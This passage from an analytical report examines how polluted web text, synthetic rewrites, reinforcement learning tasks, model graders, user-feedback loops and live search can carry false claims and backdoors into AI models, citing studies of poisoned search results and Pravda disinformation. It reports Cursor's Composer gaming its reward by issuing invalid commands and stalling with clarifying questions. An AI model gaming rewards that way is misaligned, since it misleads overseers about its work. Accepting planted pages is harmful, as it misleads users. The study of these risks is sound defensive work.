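Commercial training is very different from these closed loops. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI text, so most of a new crawl is still human, and developers also have the old crawls. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse after one generation of training on rewritten web pages, but did see the predicted pattern with mixtures containing generated textbooks. A sudden breakdown seems unlikely, but a slow loss of obscure facts is more plausible, especially if a developer replaces web pages with generated text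 instead of adding to them.

The sampling that removes rare knowledge also removes rare poison. If the two documents about the disease had contained a false claim instead, that claim would be just as likely to disappear. For much the same reason, little poison appeared when Liang and colleagues gave their models ordinary prompts. Rewriting works through a collection document by document, so it preserves more of the rare material, including any poison.

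### Which harms get through

The premise that replacement data is clean holds better for some harms than for others:

| Harm | Rewritten web pages | New text from a polluted model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of quality and diversity | Clearer wording, but some lost detail | Rare knowledge fades over generations unless real data stays in the mixture |
| False beliefs | About two thirds of claims survive | Few appear on average, but more when prompts cover the subject |
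| Changes in how a model acts | Likely to survive, though untested | Can pass on, even through unrelated text if the models share a base |
| Backdoors | Rewriting destroys most artificial triggers | Ordinary prompts rarely bring them out, but a closely related student may still acquire them |

Synthetic data helps most against crude backdoors, the harm that diluting web text does least to prevent. A developer worried about these backdoors has a good reason to rewrite pages instead of just adding more code. Rewriting does much less against false beliefs, because the rewriting model can't distinguish a fluent false claim from a true one. To keep false claims out, the developer would have to check the claims or choose source pages more carefully before a model turned each page into several new ones.

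## Reinforcement learning and live web access as points of entry

A developer can use compute for reinforcement learning without adding documents for the model to imitate. The effect on the model's exposure to pollution depends on whether the developer also cuts pretraining, and on where the tasks, rewards and any pages the model reads come from.

### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

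In June 2025, the industry research firm SemiAnalysis reported that AI companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Singh reports that in 2026, by contrast, Xiaomi's AI team, MiMo, split the compute for its final model about equally between pretraining and post-training. The figure is second-hand, from an interview with the team's head. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may have received less than half of the compute.

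Singh also claims that Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, used more compute for reinforcement learning than for next-token training. Cursor's public figures are not detailed enough to confirm this or rule it out. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL". The additional training includes next-token prediction, because Composer 2.5, like its predecessor, had further pretraining on code before reinforcement learning, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. If the other 15% is the compute that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train the base model, Kimi K2.5, Singh's claim is true only if reinforcement learning took at least 59% of Cursor's own share (50 ÷ 85).

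The leading closed developers reveal less. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), but doesn't separate it from pretraining. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate compute, which would help if the figures separated the two stages within a final training run. Company-wide totals would not be enough, because final runs made up only a small share of research spending at the three companies Epoch AI examined.

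There is indirect evidence that AI training is shifting toward reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning. Research on small models suggests that the shift may have limits. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models and found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share first rises, then falls, and pretraining always gets the most compute.

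### Adding reinforcement learning or replacing pretraining

Spending a larger share of compute on reinforcement learning doesn't by itself reduce the amount of web text in training. If Microsoft kept the pretraining run of MAI-Base-1 unchanged and spent an equal amount of compute on reinforcement learning, the model would still train on 4.5 trillion tokens of general web text. If Microsoft instead kept total compute fixed and moved half of the pretraining budget to reinforcement learning, a model of the same size would train on about 2.2 trillion tokens of web text. That would halve the number of polluted documents in its training data, but it would still train on about nine times as much web text as GPT-3 did.

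Reinforcement learning can also delay exposure by extending the life of an old base model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Reusing a base model is much like freezing a web corpus, because pages published after the original crawl can't enter through pretraining. The protection was accidental, and it was temporary because OpenAI has since returned to improving its pretraining.

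Another limit is that Composer 2.5, however much reinforcement learning Cursor used, started from Moonshot AI's model and therefore from whatever web text Moonshot AI had chosen. Cursor has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That model will need its own pretraining corpus.

### Why checked rewards teach few false claims

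Xia (2025) describes MiMo-7B, an early Xiaomi reasoning model whose developers used 130,000 mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the program gives each one a score, and training makes the better solutions more likely. In a simplified form of the method Shen and colleagues used, the strength of each adjustment is:

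adjustment = the solution's reward − the average reward for that problem

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are correct. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training adjusts the model according to the difference between each solution's reward and that average, which is +0.75 for the correct solutions and -0.25 for the wrong ones. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

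A false claim about vaccines or car brands has no obvious way into this process, because a solution that mentioned the claim would earn no extra reward. The reward also carries very little information, since a pass or fail result conveys at most one bit, the amount in a single yes-or-no answer, and an attempt at a hard task can run to more than a million tokens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining. Even a short false sentence takes dozens of bits to spell out, so a model would be very unlikely to learn one from pass or fail results alone.

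A developer can also inspect 130,000 problems far more closely than the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3. But one bit can be enough to select between behaviours that a model already has, so reinforcement learning's low information rate does not protect against faults from pretraining.

### What reinforcement learning builds on

Shen and colleagues could trace what reinforcement learning added because they controlled every stage of training. They pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on generated lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A model's error at the end of pretraining predicted how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced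 some incorrect moves.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested how much a model must see in pretraining before reinforcement learning can build on it. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic problems set in different everyday situations, such as a zoo or a school. One situation was absent from pretraining or appeared rarely, and only in the simplest problems. Reinforcement learning then covered it thoroughly, with problems of every difficulty. When that situation made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the models failed to carry their skills over to it. At 1%, they could solve even problems that took 20 steps.

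This is mildly reassuring about skills that a model might pick up from pollution. Agents' posts are likely to make up far less than 0.1% of a large corpus, which may be too little for reinforcement learning to develop into a new ability. However, the experiment used tiny models and artificial problems, and a large model may need a smaller share. It also didn't test whether existing faults survive reinforcement learning, and the command-running backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments survived it almost intact.

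### Tasks built from public material

Developers need huge numbers of tasks, and public websites are a convenient source. Shen and colleagues took 156,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Chess is an unusually safe case because a strong chess program can verify the solutions. For a factual question, the "correct" answer may itself come from a web page. If that page is wrong, the checking program rewards the false answer and penalises the true one every time the model attempts the question.

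Developers' use of public material to build tasks is well documented, but the harm from polluted answer keys is a conjecture. It would probably be greatest for obscure facts, because a developer has few other sources to check them against. Mathematics is less vulnerable. The model would rarely reach the particular wrong answer in the key, and if no attempt earns a reward, the model is not adjusted, so the error would mostly just waste the attempts.

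Software tasks have a similar weakness. A developer might take a public repository, ask the model to fix a bug, and use the repository's tests to decide whether it succeeded. An agent or attacker who publishes a repository could write tests that accept insecure code. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and verify the environments in which the next version trains. A fault in the older model could affect which tasks the newer one trains on, although Cursor has reported no such case.

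### Training with live search

A model with a search tool can open a polluted page during a training task. Microsoft AI says that MAI-Thinking-1 learned to use external tools during reinforcement learning, though tool use doesn't necessarily include searching the live web. A model that opens a page doesn't have to be trained to imitate its text. Shen and colleagues, for example, left the opponent's chess moves out of the calculation during fine-tuning because the environment supplied them, and developers can treat search results the same way.

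A model could learn from search how far to trust what it finds. Suppose a planted page gives a wrong answer and the developer's answer key is right. The model would earn a reward when it checks other sources but not when it believes the page, so it should become more careful. If the answer key comes from the same polluted web, training would reward the model for believing the page. Both outcomes are conjectures, but they suggest that the quality of the answer key matters more than how much pollution the search tool returns.

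Pages written by other agents pose a more specific risk. If a model in training found cheating tips like those on the German programming wiki, and the tips worked, it would earn rewards for using them, and training would strengthen its habit of looking for them. The page would then have changed the model's behaviour even though the model never trained on the page's words. A developer could avoid this by giving the model a fixed, checked collection of pages to search, though this would make training less realistic.

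### Graders that are trained models

No program can check whether a reply is tactful or an essay persuasive, so developers often have another model assign the reward. Microsoft AI trained one of the three specialist models behind MAI-Thinking-1 for helpfulness and safety, using signals about human preferences. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute used to evaluate answers as part of the reinforcement learning budget and treats reward quality as something developers can improve by using more compute.

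These graders usually start from pretrained language models, so they can carry over biases from web text. A grader that absorbed the claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault might give slightly higher scores to answers that recommend Citroën. Only differences between answers to the same question affect training, so the bias would have no effect when every answer was neutral. When the answers did differ on this point, it would push the model toward Citroën every time.

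*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* showed that traits can pass through an AI grader's scores, but the researchers gave the grader those traits deliberately. It is still a conjecture that a polluted web page could bias a grader and, through its scores, the model being trained. A developer can reduce the risk by using several graders built on different base models, provided that the same false claim hasn't reached all of them.

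### User conversations kept for training

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its Composer model on what users do. Cursor releases a version, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. The full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor used an earlier form of the method for Tab, its model for suggesting code, and took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect its data. By comparison, web pages took about a year to reach Olmo 3.

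The method produced modest improvements in a test on Composer 1.5. The share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned two unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the second problem in its monitoring and changed the reward.

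No one planted these faults, but they show that a flaw in how a company interprets users' reactions can change a model within days or even hours. It is conjecture that outsiders could exploit this, but a group with many accounts might, for instance, accept insecure code and reject safe code so that the model writes insecure code more often. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is noisy and requires large batches, so a handful of accounts would have little effect among billions of tokens. Cursor also tests each version before release, which should catch a general decline in coding ability but could miss a rare behaviour that none of the tests trigger.

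Polluted web text can enter the same way without an attacker. A user might ask Composer to follow a tutorial that an agent wrote. If the code runs and the user keeps it, the company's system counts the result as a success, even if the tutorial recommended an unsafe setting. Users have some chance of noticing a fault in code, but people who ask a chatbot about a subject they don't know are less able to recognize a false answer and rate it poorly.

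### What deployed models read on the web

When a deployed chatbot searches the web, a polluted page can enter its context, the text it uses to answer, without changing its parameters. The page can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and a single page may be enough. The company can end the effect by blocking the page, whereas removing a belief learned in pretraining requires further training. Training on a smaller share of web text offers no direct protection against this exposure, and might even increase it if a model that knows fewer obscure facts has to search for them more often.

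Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* measured how easily planted pages mislead search agents. The company used 641 difficult questions from BrowseComp, a test in which an agent must find something that fits several clues. For each question it chose a wrong answer that some model had previously given, then had a model write an authoritative-sounding page in support of it. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open models from OpenAI, and searched a closed collection of documents instead of the live web. The results below are for both models in the first row and for the larger one in the other two:

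| Where the planted text appeared | Planted pages | Final answers that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted directly into the search results | One for each question | About 80% |
| Among more than 100,000 clean documents, tailored to each question | 641 | 22.9% |
| Among more than 100,000 clean documents, supporting separate facts | 1,923 | 18.5% |

Adding the tailored pages to the collection reduced the larger model's accuracy from 21.9% to 9.0%. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence after finding a planted page, even when they found no support for it elsewhere. If an agent believes a planted page about 80% of the time it finds one, the 22.9% result implies that it found the page for roughly 29% of the questions. Each question had only one such page among more than 100,000 documents, so the page's effect depended on whether the search tool ranked it highly and hardly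 at all on its share of the collection.

These rates probably overstate the danger for ordinary questions. The clean agents answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly, so they seldom had good evidence to weigh against the planted page. Some of the matching answers may also have been mistakes the agents would have made anyway, because Salesforce chose wrong answers that models had already produced. But Salesforce counted only exact matches, which misses successful attacks with slightly different wording. Salesforce also has an interest in the result, because it sells protection for AI agents. Stronger models may be more careful than the two it tested.

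### Chatbots that repeat the Pravda network

The Pravda network provides a test on the live web. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. *AI and Data Voids* by Sadeghi (2025), an editor at NewsGuard, reports that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time and often cited Pravda articles directly. An audit in July 2024 had found a similar rate, 31.75%, for claims from another Russian operation, Storm-1516.

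The citations suggest that many of the failures came from search rather than training, and in some cases the dates do too. Russian state media invented a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen after an attack on 17 January 2025, and several chatbots later repeated the story. Any of them whose training data ended before that date could have learned of the pilot only from a page it retrieved. So although DFRLab found tens of thousands of Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a chatbot repeating a Pravda claim is not evidence that those pages changed its parameters.

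NewsGuard's figures apply to prompts about selected false claims, so they don't mean a third of all answers about Russia are wrong. The chatbots did well on events that many outlets had covered. All except DeepSeek's correctly attributed the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha to Russian forces. They did worse on obscure stories. In a January 2025 test in seven languages, they also did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in training data.

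Blocking known sites has a limited effect. In NewsGuard's audit of May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated the same stories, citing other unreliable Russian sites instead. The Pravda network has about 150 sites and keeps adding more, and most of what it publishes comes from other sources. Developers can block a page in minutes, but they also have to recognise its claims when they appear elsewhere. NewsGuard sells a data feed for that purpose, so it too has a commercial interest in the problem.

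### Whether polluted answers return to training

A false claim that a chatbot finds through search could reach a later model's parameters if the company saves the conversation and trains on it. Chatbots are known to repeat planted claims, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Cursor all use some user data in training. But none of the tests followed a single claim from search result to trained model, so the full sequence is a conjecture.

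Whether a chatbot's false claims enter later training data depends largely on how the company uses its transcripts. Training on whole conversations would keep the claims. When Microsoft draws fine-tuning data from Copilot, it keeps only the user's prompt, so a false claim in the original answer would return only if the user had repeated it in the prompt or the model writing the new response made the same mistake.

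Agentic traces, which are step-by-step records of an agent using its tools, carry more web text than chats do. Singh notes that developers now include these traces in mid-training and sometimes in pretraining. If the agent searched the web, the trace may contain the pages it opened, and next-token prediction would teach the model to imitate those pages unless the developer excluded them. A published data mixture might list such traces as synthetic or agentic data, which would understate the web's share.

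As a rough calculation, if a company trained on 10 million saved conversations, one in 10,000 of them touched on a particular planted claim, and the chatbot repeated it in a third of those, about 330 conversations would contain the claim. That is well below the 2,000 to 10,000 documents that *Believe It or Not* found necessary for a model to start believing a false fact. The number could exceed that range for a popular claim or a larger set of conversations, but the one-third rate is high because NewsGuard aimed its questions at false claims.

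Chatbots' answers can also return to training data through the open web. Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have quoted chatbots to support unfounded stories. A crawler can then collect such an article, and a detector of machine-written text may pass it because a journalist wrote most of it. Saved transcripts are easier to clean, since a company can record which pages each answer relied on and remove the affected conversations once it learns that a source is bad.
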